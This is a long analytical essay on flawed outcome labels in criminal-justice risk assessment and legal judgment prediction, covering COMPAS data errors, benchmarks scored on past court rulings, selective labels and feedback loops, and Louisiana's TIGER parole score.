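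*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, recommends placing more confidence in studies of outcomes such as failure to appear, because these outcomes are more likely to be accurate and do not depend on police resources. This is a fair point about missed dates, but even those records vary with local practice. According to Kennedy and colleagues, courts usually record a failure to appear by issuing a warrant. Some judges issue one immediately, some wait until the end of the day, and others allow a grace period. Two people who arrive three hours late for the same kind of hearing may therefore get different labels. Even an accurate record of missed dates would not show whether people had fled.

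Partnership on AI proposes that courts collect data distinguishing intentional from unintentional absences. This would fix much of the problem with using missed court dates to measure flight, but the group says that consistent definitions and data are lacking. Courts would also have to judge people's intentions, which are harder to record than absences.

Most papers that use the COMPAS data leave out flight, so they avoid the problem of using missed court dates as a stand-in for it. ProPublica did not analyse COMPAS's separate score for failure to appear, and it did not count an arrest for missing court as recidivism.

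### Errors in the COMPAS labels

ProPublica's COMPAS labels also count new arrests over two years, including arrests made after a defendant's case had closed. Bao and colleagues object that a pretrial score does not cover such arrests, which call for a new assessment. ProPublica chose two years because Northpointe's guide said the recidivism score was meant to predict a new offence within that time. The label is therefore reasonable for testing Northpointe's claim, but poor for testing decisions about release before trial.

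ProPublica also followed people for unequal periods. Its criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they were assessed by 1 April 2014. It correctly removed people assessed after that date who had no new arrest, but it kept those who had one, so everyone in the file with a later assessment date is labeled a recidivist.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* shows that ProPublica kept 998 recidivists it should have removed from its file of 7,214 people. Without them, the two-year recidivism rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The share of people with medium or high scores who were rearrested falls from 61 to 52 percent, and the share of people with low scores who were not rearrested rises from 69 to 76 percent.

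The correction leaves the false positive rate at 32 percent, because that rate depends only on people without a new arrest and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changes, because the 998 recidivists it does remove had much the same mix of scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds: among people with no new arrest, about 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had medium or high scores.

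The mistake matters more for a benchmark, because models trained on the file learn a base rate (the share of people with the outcome) that is much too high. Researchers can correct the mistake by dropping everyone assessed after 1 April 2014, but not all do. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, published in 2026, appears to use the uncorrected data, since its 5,278 defendants match the number of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's original two-year sample.

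### Possible repairs

Researchers often use convictions instead of arrests. In *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 earlier studies of machine learning and recidivism, seven of which used convictions. They argue for doing the same with the UK's Police National Computer, while accepting that undetected crime would still be missing. Using convictions removes many mistaken arrests and weak cases, but it still leaves out people whom police never caught. If two-thirds of the arrests in both groups of the earlier example led to a conviction, the recorded rates would be 10 and 6 percent, and group A would still look two-thirds more dangerous.

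Convictions also depend on prosecutors' decisions and the pressure on defendants to plead guilty. Gouldin notes that most defendants held in New York's Rikers Island jail will plead guilty, even if innocent, when a plea means immediate release. Their convictions may partly result from detention.

Surveys provide evidence that does not come from arrests. Partnership on AI suggests reweighting arrest data with the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people about crimes against them, or with surveys that ask people about their own offending. In the example, a good survey would show that both groups reoffend at 30 percent and that the arrest figures were misleading. But a benchmark needs a label for each person, and the survey would not identify the 150 people in group A and 210 in group B who reoffended without being arrested.

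Self-reports can supply individual labels if researchers question the same people whose scores they are testing. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that adding self-reports improves the measurement of violence and crime. However, Fogliato and colleagues point out that self-report data come mainly from young people in a few places. One example is a long-running study of adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Victim surveys work only for crimes with a victim who saw the offender. Partnership on AI warns that reweighting is easy to get wrong and that researchers need an accepted way to check the result. Some of its members oppose risk assessment tools because they doubt that good enough data exist.

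Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds for several imperfect outcomes, such as rearrest and failure to appear. But agreement between outcomes, like agreement between instruments, can be falsely reassuring if the same circumstances affect both. Poor defendants, for example, might be rearrested more often because they live in heavily policed areas, and miss more court dates because they have trouble getting there.

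Another option is sensitivity analysis, which leaves the labels unchanged and calculates how wrong they would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied it to the COMPAS data in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They use α for the share of a group who are "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the labels for Black defendants are correct, so α describes the extra hidden recidivists among white defendants. They acknowledge that these assumptions are implausible and show how to relax the second.

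In ProPublica's data, 1,488 of 2,454 white defendants had no new arrest, and 349 of those had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 23 percent. Suppose α is 12 percent, enough to make white defendants' true reoffending rate equal to the recorded rate for Black defendants. Then about 294 of the 1,488 reoffended without being rearrested, and 1,194 did not reoffend. If all 294 had medium or high scores, only 55 false positives remain, a rate of 5 percent. If none did, all 349 remain, a rate of 29 percent. Either way, the rate is well below the 45 percent for Black defendants, so under these assumptions equal reoffending rates would not remove the disparity ProPublica found.

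The main argument in COMPAS's defence, that it was calibrated by race, is more fragile. Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates, but Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found that the score might not be calibrated for reoffending if α was 4 percent. At 7 percent, it could fail their test however the hidden recidivists were distributed. In another test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make it fail if they all had a score of 8. The method can also cast doubt on evidence of bias. A score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders, but an α of 3 percent could account for the difference.

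Sensitivity analysis is the most defensible of these repairs because it doesn't require anyone to invent the missing labels. But it can't reveal the true value of α or which group has more hidden recidivists. The COMPAS analysis assumed there were more among white defendants, but the later study of violent crime suggests that for robbery and assault there may be more among Black offenders.

The range of possible results can also be too wide to be useful. The AUC of COMPAS for white defendants is about 0.69 with the recorded labels, but with an α of 12 percent it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Researchers could narrow the range by making assumptions about who avoids arrest, but they would need outside evidence to justify them. Without that evidence, a slightly higher score on a rearrest benchmark is no reason to think that one algorithm predicts crime better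 than another.

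## Past rulings as the answer key for language models

Researchers also build benchmarks from what courts decided rather than what defendants did afterwards. They give a model the facts of a past case, ask it for the charge, the prison term or the bail decision, and score it by how often its answer matches the court's. Researchers call this task legal judgment prediction, and much of the recent work on it uses large language models.

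Arrest records are a patchy measure of crime, but a published ruling directly records what a court ordered. Rulings are therefore valid labels if the claim is only that a model can predict them. They become a problem when people treat them as correct decisions, or treat a model's agreement with them as evidence that it would judge well.

### From CAIL2018 to language models

The best-known early dataset, *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), contains 2,676,075 criminal cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published online. One of the co-authors worked at that court. Models must predict the relevant articles of law, the charge and the prison term from the facts of each case. The researchers extracted these labels automatically from the judgments. A neural network predicted the right charge in 97.6 percent of test cases, but ten common charges made up 79 percent of the data,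 and the network's average success rate across all 202 charges was only 21.4 percent.

*Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports that a competition on the same data drew 601 teams. Prison terms were the hardest part to predict, and the best entry scored about 78 out of 100. Later systems are more elaborate but are often still scored against past rulings. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), language models act out a trial, and the researchers compare the simulated judge's sentence with the one in the court record.

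Bail has become another common task. More than 75 percent of people in Indian prisons are awaiting trial, and Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) hope that software can speed up prisoners' bail applications. *IBPS* describes their Indian Bail Prediction System, which uses phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft, and 150,430 judgments from five High Courts. Without extra training, phi-4 agreed with the court in 47 percent of test cases, or 33 percent when given the text of the relevant statutes. Training it on past cases raised agreement to 65 percent, and adding statutes to the training raised it to 79 percent.

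The trained model behind that last figure may have done only a few percentage points better than a rule of always granting bail. Based on the grant rates that Srivastava and colleagues report, that rule would be right in about 74 percent of the full dataset. The comparison is rough because the test cases may have had a different mix of outcomes.

In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested four vision-language models, which take both images and text. They were anticipating a time when courts might give such models a photograph of the accused along with the case file. No dataset contained both, so they paired the facts of Indian bail cases, translated from Hindi, with mugshots of unrelated prisoners in Illinois. They paired each case with photographs of Black and white men and women, so one can check whether the face changes a model's answer.

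Before any adjustment, the models' decisions matched the courts' in 42 to 58 percent of cases. The best version reached 76 percent after the researchers trained it on past cases and gave it three similar ones for reference. The error rates in the paper imply that the courts granted bail in about 63 percent of the test cases, so always granting bail would have matched the courts more often than any of the four unadjusted models did. When the models denied bail that a court had granted, their stated confidence was high about 68 percent of the time. Differences between the four groups were small and not statistically significant.

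Basu and colleagues describe these errors as denying bail to deserving people, but the label shows only that a judge granted bail, not that the person deserved it. The judge also never saw the face used in the test. The pairing is useful for detecting whether a model responds to race or sex, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well it would assess a real defendant.

Newer models agree with courts much more often. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, with audio, images and text, and used 128 of them for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 named the exact charge in 89 percent of cases and the exact sentence in 85 percent. For Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, the figures were 48 and 29 percent. The researchers withheld the outcomes and changed the participants' names, but the recordings were public, so the cases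 may have been in some models' training data.

### Facts written after the decision

A real forecast can use only what people know before the court rules. Researchers rarely have access to claim forms or case files, so they usually take the facts from the judgment, which a judge wrote to explain a decision already made. Phrases in the judgment, such as "failed to establish", can reveal the result.

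*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in 33,158 claims before UK employment tribunals. The models read only summaries written to exclude the outcome, but reviewers still saw signs of it in about a quarter of the test claims. The researchers then built a model that used only 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, and it outperformed law PhD students who had read the full summaries.

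The problem may be fixable. When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained their model, its performance barely fell, which suggests that it could also learn from legitimate information. But software had chosen the phrases, and a law professor who reviewed a sample of 30 agreed with its choices only 53 percent of the time, so other clues may have remained. The cases were employment disputes, but the same risk applies to any bail or sentencing benchmark that takes its facts from judgments.

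### Why agreement is not correctness

Even if researchers removed every such clue, a high score would not show that a model decides cases well. Courts disagree and make mistakes, scoring models on agreement with past rulings rewards imitation, and a ruling's authority depends partly on who made it and why.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines disagreement among 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In 22,361 cases, the magistrates decided whether to release someone on a personal bond or require cash bail. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Some of the matched cases probably differed in ways the data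 did not record, so these figures may overstate disagreement.

Disagreement among judges limits what a benchmark score can mean. Suppose seven of ten judges would grant bail in a case and three would refuse it. If the court assigns one of them at random and the model doesn't know which, the best prediction is "grant". It will be wrong 30 percent of the time, but those errors would not be legal mistakes. A model could score higher by learning which judge heard the case, but that wouldn't improve its knowledge of the law.

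Courts also make mistakes, which is why appeals exist. *The Law and NLP* (2023) objects that legal judgment prediction treats rulings as ground truth even though factors other than the facts and the law influence them. A few random mistakes would add noise to a benchmark without favouring any particular model. A mistake that many rulings share is worse, because a model can learn it.

Suppose that the maximum sentence for an offence is 12 months and that 100 cases all call for the maximum. In 60 of them the court gives 12 months. In the other 40 it gives 24, because local judges wrongly count old convictions twice. The CAIL2018 competition scored prison terms with the formula

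d = |ln(t + 1) − ln(p + 1)|

where t is the court's sentence in months and p is the predicted one. A prediction gets a full mark if d is no more than 0.2. The mark then falls in steps of 0.2, reaching zero when d is above 1.

A model that answers "12 months" every time applies the law correctly in all 100 cases. It gets full marks for 60 of them, but for the other 40, d is about 0.65, so each earns 0.4 of a mark and the total is 76. A model that copies the court exactly scores 100. A model that adds a third to each of the court's sentences, giving 16 or 32 months, scores 80, although all 100 of its sentences are unlawful.

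*JusticeAxis* has a version of this problem. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's decision and two kinds of failure, including a "rigid" one that applies the statute without regard to the circumstances. If a court departed from the usual sentence and a model did not, the model's answer counts as rigid. That is reasonable when the court had good grounds for departing, but the scoring is the same when it did not.

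One possible remedy is to test whether models can find mistakes in judgments. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered Chinese criminal judgments to introduce six kinds of error, including sentences outside the legal limits, in a set of 8,700 documents. The best of 14 language models was right 92 percent of the time about whether a judgment contained an error. This is a better test of legal knowledge than agreement with past rulings alone, because a model has to reject unlawful sentences. But the original judgments are still the answer key, so a model would lose marks for noticing a judge's real mistake that the researchers had missed.

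Imitation can also reproduce bias. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed single details in Chinese criminal judgments that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial. They tested 16 language models on the resulting 177,100 versions of case facts. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, changing a detail altered the models' sentences in more than 15 percent of documents on average, and 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting showed statistically significant bias. The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average.

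The models' biases often ran in the same direction as those earlier studies had found in courts. Where sex affected the sentence, women generally received shorter terms, and people with rural household registration tended to receive longer ones. Models that came closer to the courts' sentences were also more biased. That would be expected if models learn unfair patterns along with lawful ones, but a correlation across so few models can't prove it. Some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments do not normally mention, so court records cannot be the only source of bias.

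*LLMs on Trial* avoids part of the answer-key problem. It tests for bias by comparing a model's sentences for two versions of the same case, which works even if the court's own sentence was wrong. Researchers could also score judges and models against what defendants later did, as a trial in Wisconsin did when it compared a judge with a language model, but that brings back the problems with records of arrests and missed court dates.

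Even a perfect prediction of a ruling has no legal authority. A bail order binds a defendant because a judge with the power to make it heard both sides and gave reasons, and because the order can be appealed. Even a mistaken order usually stays in force until a court changes it. A judge could give a model's suggestion legal force by adopting it, but would still owe the defendant reasons. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach a legally correct answer through invalid steps.

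Some evidence suggests that a model's outcome scores reveal little about its reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports human ratings of 60 answers about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Ratings of how comprehensive the reasoning was had almost no correlation with whether the model predicted the right outcome (r = 0.08). The sample was small and most ratings were near the top of the scale, so any relationship would be hard to detect. Still, anyone who wants to know whether a model reasons well should assess its reasoning directly.

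### The dispute over predicting prison terms

These problems became part of a wider argument about whether researchers should do such work at all. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used Chinese court records to predict a prison term for each charge against a defendant and then the total. The paper caused some debate when it was presented at a leading conference on language technology.

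Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, used it as a test case for deciding what such conferences should publish. They applied standard questions about datasets and found several problems. The paper they examined mentioned no ethical review and no contact with defendants or court officials. The data left out first names but kept surnames and places, which could identify people. The paper gave no information about the judges whose decisions supplied the labels, despite evidence of demographic bias in legal decisions elsewhere. If a court later annulled a conviction, the dataset might still present that person as guilty.

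Leins and colleagues also worried about the model being used as intended. Chen and colleagues had suggested that it could help judges check each other's sentences. Leins and colleagues asked how much weight a judge should give it and what biases it might have learned. They thought it arguable that algorithms should have no part in decisions about human freedom, but their practical proposals were milder. They wanted researchers to publish a statement describing each new dataset, and suggested a structured risk assessment for each release of code or a model. They doubted that the organisation behind the conference should act as an ethical gatekeeper.

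Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defended the research. Both had helped to build an earlier system that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They mainly argued that academic freedom creates a presumption in favour of research, so critics must show a real probability of harm, not just a theoretical possibility. They thought Leins and colleagues had not done so, having given no evidence that Chinese courts planned to decide cases this way. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras acknowledged that they were not experts on China and might be wrong.

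On privacy, Tsarapatsanis and Aletras replied that the court had already made the records public. Many legal traditions value open judgments because they let people scrutinise the state's use of force, and strict European ideas of data protection are not universal. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras also warned against "moralism", meaning judging research by moral standards more demanding than the law and basic norms such as not harming others. They argued that reviewers should weigh academic freedom against other values, without claiming that it always outweighs them.

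Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's argument is strongest as a case against banning publication on the basis of speculation, but their estimate of the risk has become harder to defend. The organisers of the CAIL2018 competition already hoped that such systems would serve as a reference for judges, and the 2026 survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* reports that courts increasingly use language models to sort cases, draft documents and review decisions. These uses stop short of letting software set prison terms, but they make its influence on real cases more than a theoretical possibility. By Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's own standard, critics now have more evidence than they did in 2021.

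Tsarapatsanis and Aletras also argued that the courts were responsible for any unfair treatment in the dataset, which merely records it. This is a good defence of keeping and studying the records, but a weaker one of using them as an answer key, because researchers then reward models for repeating the unfair treatment.

### Uses that need only agreement

Agreement with past rulings is a fair test of a model meant to describe or predict what courts do. A defendant deciding whether to apply for bail might want to know how often local judges grant it in similar cases, even if those judges are too strict. A model that predicted the legally correct decision instead of the likely one would be less useful to that defendant. A predictive model would still need to be more accurate than simple rules such as "always grant", and to use only facts available before the hearing.

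Researchers can also use prediction to study inconsistency. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a method that trains a separate "virtual judge" on the rulings of each Chinese province and then gives all of them the same cases. If their predictions consistently differ, the provinces may be treating similar defendants differently. Researchers don't have to decide which province is right. Such work can be controversial. Leins and colleagues note that in 2019 France made algorithmic analysis of judges' decisions a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

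Finding unusual sentences or bail decisions is perhaps the most attractive use, because a person can then review them. Manchanda and colleagues tried something similar in Texas. For each magistrate, they generated many simple models that fitted the decisions about equally well, then looked for decisions that none of the models could reproduce. These made up 2 to 33 percent of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records and police paperwork for a sample of them and found an ordinary explanation for each. Either the data contained an error, the person faced charges in another county, or the magistrate had mentioned details missing from the dataset.

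An unusual decision is therefore a reason to look at the file, not evidence that the judge did something wrong. The method also can't detect a mistake that nearly all judges make. If the judges in the earlier example had given the unlawful 24 months in 95 of the 100 cases, outlier-detection software would have flagged the five lawful sentences.

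## How release decisions and policy shape the data

A court that keeps someone in jail until trial never learns what that person would have done if released. Records of rearrests and missed court dates therefore cover only people judges released, and judges do not release people at random. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It would remain even if police caught every offender and clerks made no mistakes. The records also reflect the bail laws, court services and policing of their time, all of which change.

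### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose that 1,000 defendants come before a court. Judges release 700 and detain 300, and police rearrest 140 of the 700 before trial. The rearrest rate among released people is 20 percent, but it could have been quite different if judges had released everyone. If none of the 300 detained people would have had a new arrest, the rate would have been 140 out of 1,000, or 14 percent. If all of them would have, it would have been 440 out of 1,000, or 44 percent. In general,

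overall rate = 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × q

where q is the unknown rearrest rate for the detained group. The distance between the two limits equals the share of people detained, so the problem is much smaller in a court that detains 5 percent than in one that detains 30 percent. Collecting more records of the same kind does not narrow the range.

Researchers could fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained people would behave like released people with the same charges and criminal history. But judges see and hear things that the dataset lacks. Suppose 100 defendants have each missed three earlier court dates. The judge releases only the 20 who brought a relative willing to drive them to court, and 18 of them turn up. A model trained on those 20 would predict a 10 percent chance of missing court for anyone with three missed dates, including the 80 who had nobody to drive them.

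The missing outcomes can also change which algorithm ranks first on a benchmark. Suppose that algorithm A predicts correctly for 490 of the 700 released people and algorithm B for 476, so the benchmark ranks A first. If the two algorithms make different predictions about 40 of the 300 detained people, exactly one of them is right about each of the 40. Over all 1,000 defendants, A could be anywhere from 54 correct predictions ahead of B to 26 behind. A's lead is certain only if the algorithms disagree about fewer than 14 detained people. Researchers can count the disagreements without knowing any outcomes, but the dataset must include the detained people.

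Comparing an algorithm with judges raises a similar difficulty, which D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains in a commentary on a statistical method that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried out on a randomised trial in Wisconsin. If a tool would detain someone whom a judge released, the records show whether that person got into trouble. If it would release someone whom a judge detained, they don't. The range of possible differences between the tool's performance and the judges' has a width of

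(1 + ℓ) × share of people the tool would release but judges detained

where ℓ is the cost of detaining someone needlessly, relative to the cost of releasing someone who then offends or misses court. If a tool would release 60 of the 300 detained people and both mistakes count equally, the width is 2 × 0.06, or 12 percentage points. Existing records are therefore most informative about tools that would make judges stricter. They are least informative about tools that would let many more people out, which is what many supporters of bail reform want.

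### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' decisions then show what happens when people whom the strict judges would have detained are released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* to compare an algorithm with judges in New York City. Their data covered more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They focused on missed court dates because New York law directed judges to consider only the risk of flight.

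Suppose lenient judges see 1,000 defendants and release 800, of whom 150 miss court. Strict judges see 1,000 similar defendants and release 700, of whom 115 miss court. The researchers use the algorithm to pick the 100 riskiest people among the 800 whom the lenient judges released. If 50 of those 100 missed court, detaining all 100 would have left 700 people free and 100 missed appearances, 15 fewer than under the strict judges. The researchers know every outcome they need for this calculation because the lenient judges released all 800.

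This comparison depends on the two groups of judges seeing similar defendants. It also tests only an algorithm that adds to the lenient judges' detentions, so it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even those judges kept in jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the algorithm made every decision. They estimated that it could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7 percent without increasing jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed appearances. These best-known results of the study rest on weaker evidence than the comparison between judges, because the researchers had to use data on released people with similar records to estimate how detained people would have behaved. They tested how much their conclusions depended on this step, but such tests cannot establish what detained people would have done if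 released.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used differences between judges to test whether an algorithm would treat Black and white defendants differently when they had the same potential for misconduct, defined as missing court or being arrested again before trial. Their data covered 595,186 cases in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, heard by 268 judges with at least 100 cases each. The judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants.

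For each judge, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among released people of each race with the judge's release rate. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone and so had no missing outcomes. For instance, if the misconduct rate is 25 percent for judges who release 60 percent of defendants and 30 percent for judges who release 80 percent, a straight line implies 35 percent for a judge who releases everyone. With real data and a more flexible curve, the estimates were 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants. This 9-point gap is larger than the 6.6-point gap among people whom judges actually released.

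Arnold and colleagues trained a machine learning model on the released defendants, without data on race, ethnicity or gender, and set it to recommend release for 73 percent of people, the same share as the judges. They extended a second trend in the same way to estimate the share of defendants the model would release who would then commit misconduct. This was 22.6 percent of all white defendants and 21.3 percent of all Black defendants. Dividing these figures by each group's misconduct rate shows that the model would release about 65 percent of the white defendants who would have missed court or been arrested again (22.6 ÷ 34.6), but only 49 percent of the Black defendants who would have done so (21.3 ÷ 43.6).

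Among people who would not have committed misconduct, the racial gap was much smaller and usually not statistically significant. Averaged over both kinds of people, the model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That is about three quarters of the total 10.4-point gap in its recommendations. A simpler model inspired by the Public Safety Assessment gave a similar result, 6.7 points of a total gap of 9.1.

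The same calculation using only released defendants gave a figure 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Selective labels therefore had little effect on this measure of discrimination in New York, which is good evidence that they don't always ruin an evaluation. But New York's judges released most defendants, and the effect could be larger in a court that releases fewer. The study also didn't test whether selective labels would change the ranking of a large set of algorithms.

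The method works only if courts assign judges almost at random. New York used a rotating calendar, and Arnold and colleagues found that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The result also depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. Three kinds of curve gave estimates between 7.9 and 8.6 points, so the choice of curve made little difference here. Unlike the researchers in many studies of this kind, Arnold and colleagues did not have to assume that judges agree about which defendants are riskiest.

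A rural county with two judges could not use this method. Nor does it correct the problems with arrests as a measure of crime.

### Data from before a reform

New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies in January 2020, so both of these studies describe a system that has since changed. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead* (2018), argued that such changes make older data misleading. Many bail reforms come with measures that help people return to court, such as text message reminders, transport or community supervision. A tool built on records from before these measures will predict the risks of the old system. Koepke and Robinson called its outputs "zombie predictions" and warned that they would tend to exaggerate the danger of release.

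Suppose 20 percent of defendants in some group used to miss court, and reminders reduce this to 12 percent. A tool trained on the old records still estimates their risk at 20 percent. If the court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 15 percent, it will jail people whose true risk is below that limit. It may never discover the mistake, because people in jail can't show that they would have come to court.

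A reform can also change how defendants rank by risk. Suppose forgetful people missed court 20 percent of the time and people avoiding the court missed it 15 percent of the time. If reminders cut the rate for forgetful people to 8 percent and don't affect the other group, forgetful people become the lower risk. An algorithm that won a benchmark by ranking them as the higher risk would now rank the two groups in the wrong order.

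Koepke and Robinson's argument is strongest for reforms that directly reduce risk. A reform could also lead judges to release people with more serious records, whom older data barely cover, and the old tool could overestimate or underestimate their risk. The argument gives good reason to distrust old probabilities after a reform, but measuring the size of the error requires new data.

### Predictions that affect later data

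A policy of acting on predictions can also change the data. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other because police patrolled the first more. A department uses these records to predict that 60% of crime will occur in the first neighbourhood, so it sends 60 of its 100 patrols there and 40 to the second. If officers find one crime for every two patrols, they will record 30 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. The new records show the predicted 60% share, so a researcher who used them to validate the prediction would wrongly conclude that it was accurate.

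Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In their model, police visit one of two neighbourhoods each day, are more likely to choose the one where they have recorded more crime, and add whatever they find to the records. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime than the other, police eventually go there almost every time. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but don't necessarily remove it. Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that gives less weight to crimes police find in places they visit often. It works in the model because the department knows where it sent its officers, but a court dataset used as a benchmark usually doesn't record how heavily each defendant's neighbourhood was policed.

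*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) applies similar mathematics to people whom agencies assess repeatedly. Validation studies typically follow people for a year or two after a single assessment. But a high score can lead to detention or a strict curfew, which can make someone lose a job and make a later arrest more likely. A high score can also affect the inputs to the next one. Laufer cites research from Philadelphia that found pretrial detention increased conviction rates, and tools such as the Public Safety Assessment count past convictions.

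Laufer's model gives each person a probability p of receiving a high-risk rating and updates it after every assessment:

pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i/(i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1/(i + 1)

Here i is the number of the assessment, starting from the second, and X is 1 if the previous rating was high and 0 if it was low. If two people both start at 1/2 and the first assessment rates one high and the other low, their probabilities at the second are 2/3 and 1/3. If a person's first three ratings are all high, the probability rises to 4/5. Early ratings matter most because each new rating has less weight than the one before.

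The model is equivalent to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and returning each ball along with another of the same colour. The share of blue balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. People who began with identical risk can therefore end up with very different records by chance alone. In simulations, Laufer found that a racial bias too small to detect in a single assessment could grow into a visible difference after several.

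These simulations show that the process is possible, but they don't measure how strong it is in real courts. Laufer assumes that a high rating always raises later risk, by an amount fixed in the formula. If a high rating instead leads to effective help, such as drug treatment or job training, it lowers later risk. Fewer people with high scores then reoffend, and the score starts to look inaccurate because it led to help that worked.

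### How a rehabilitation score became a bar to parole

Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) originally developed the TIGER score (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) to decide what help prisoners needed. In 2017, the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency, awarded almost $1 million to expand the programme. The plan was to help 1,000 people at moderate or high risk prepare individually for returning to the community, and to have independent researchers test how well TIGER predicted reoffending.

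In April 2025, ProPublica and the Louisiana newsroom Verite News reported on a 2024 state law that bars prisoners from asking the parole board for early release if TIGER rates them as moderate or high risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prison population, had such ratings, though not all of them were otherwise eligible. Seven experts told the reporters that no other state used risk scores to exclude prisoners from parole automatically.

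One of the people affected was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who used a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before the parole hearing, prison officials wrote to say it would not take place because TIGER had given Alexander a moderate rating. Most of the facts TIGER uses, such as age at first arrest, work history and past parole violations, date from before a prisoner's current sentence, and it does not count what people do in prison to rehabilitate themselves.

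Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record but went before the board in 2021, when members could still weigh other evidence. A prison warden praised Allen's work on overcoming addiction, and the board voted unanimously for release. Nearly four years later, Allen was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated parole. One success does not prove the rating wrong, since many people rated moderate risk never reoffend. But the board can no longer consider evidence like the warden's praise for someone in Allen's position.

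Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that its whole purpose was to keep people from returning to prison, but its use changed more gradually than his statement suggests. The state began consulting the scores in parole decisions in 2018, and LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) promoted TIGER as a guide to who should or shouldn't get parole. At the time, LSU credited TIGER with helping to reduce the prison population, and law students used low scores to argue for their clients' release.

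The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) changed the role of the risk score in parole decisions. Under the earlier rules, a low-risk rating was apparently one of the conditions for parole by majority vote, but a unanimous panel could release someone without one, as happened with Allen. The new law requires both a unanimous vote and a low-risk rating. The rating must come from "a validated risk assessment instrument", but the law does not specify what the validation has to show.

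LSU reports that TIGER's developers used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from prison, and that the tool is at least 80 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for the one it replaced. LSU doesn't explain how it calculated accuracy. About 42 percent of parolees in the state returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would be right about 58 percent of the time. But if the 80 percent figure is correct and TIGER predicts just as well today, the claim that people with higher scores are more likely to return to prison would remain true when the law took effect.

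But the consequences of the score's mistakes would change. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in the moderate group would reoffend if released. If officials use the score to decide who gets counselling, the other 60 spend time in classes they may not need. If officials use it to decide who can apply for parole, those 60 stay in prison even though they would not have reoffended.

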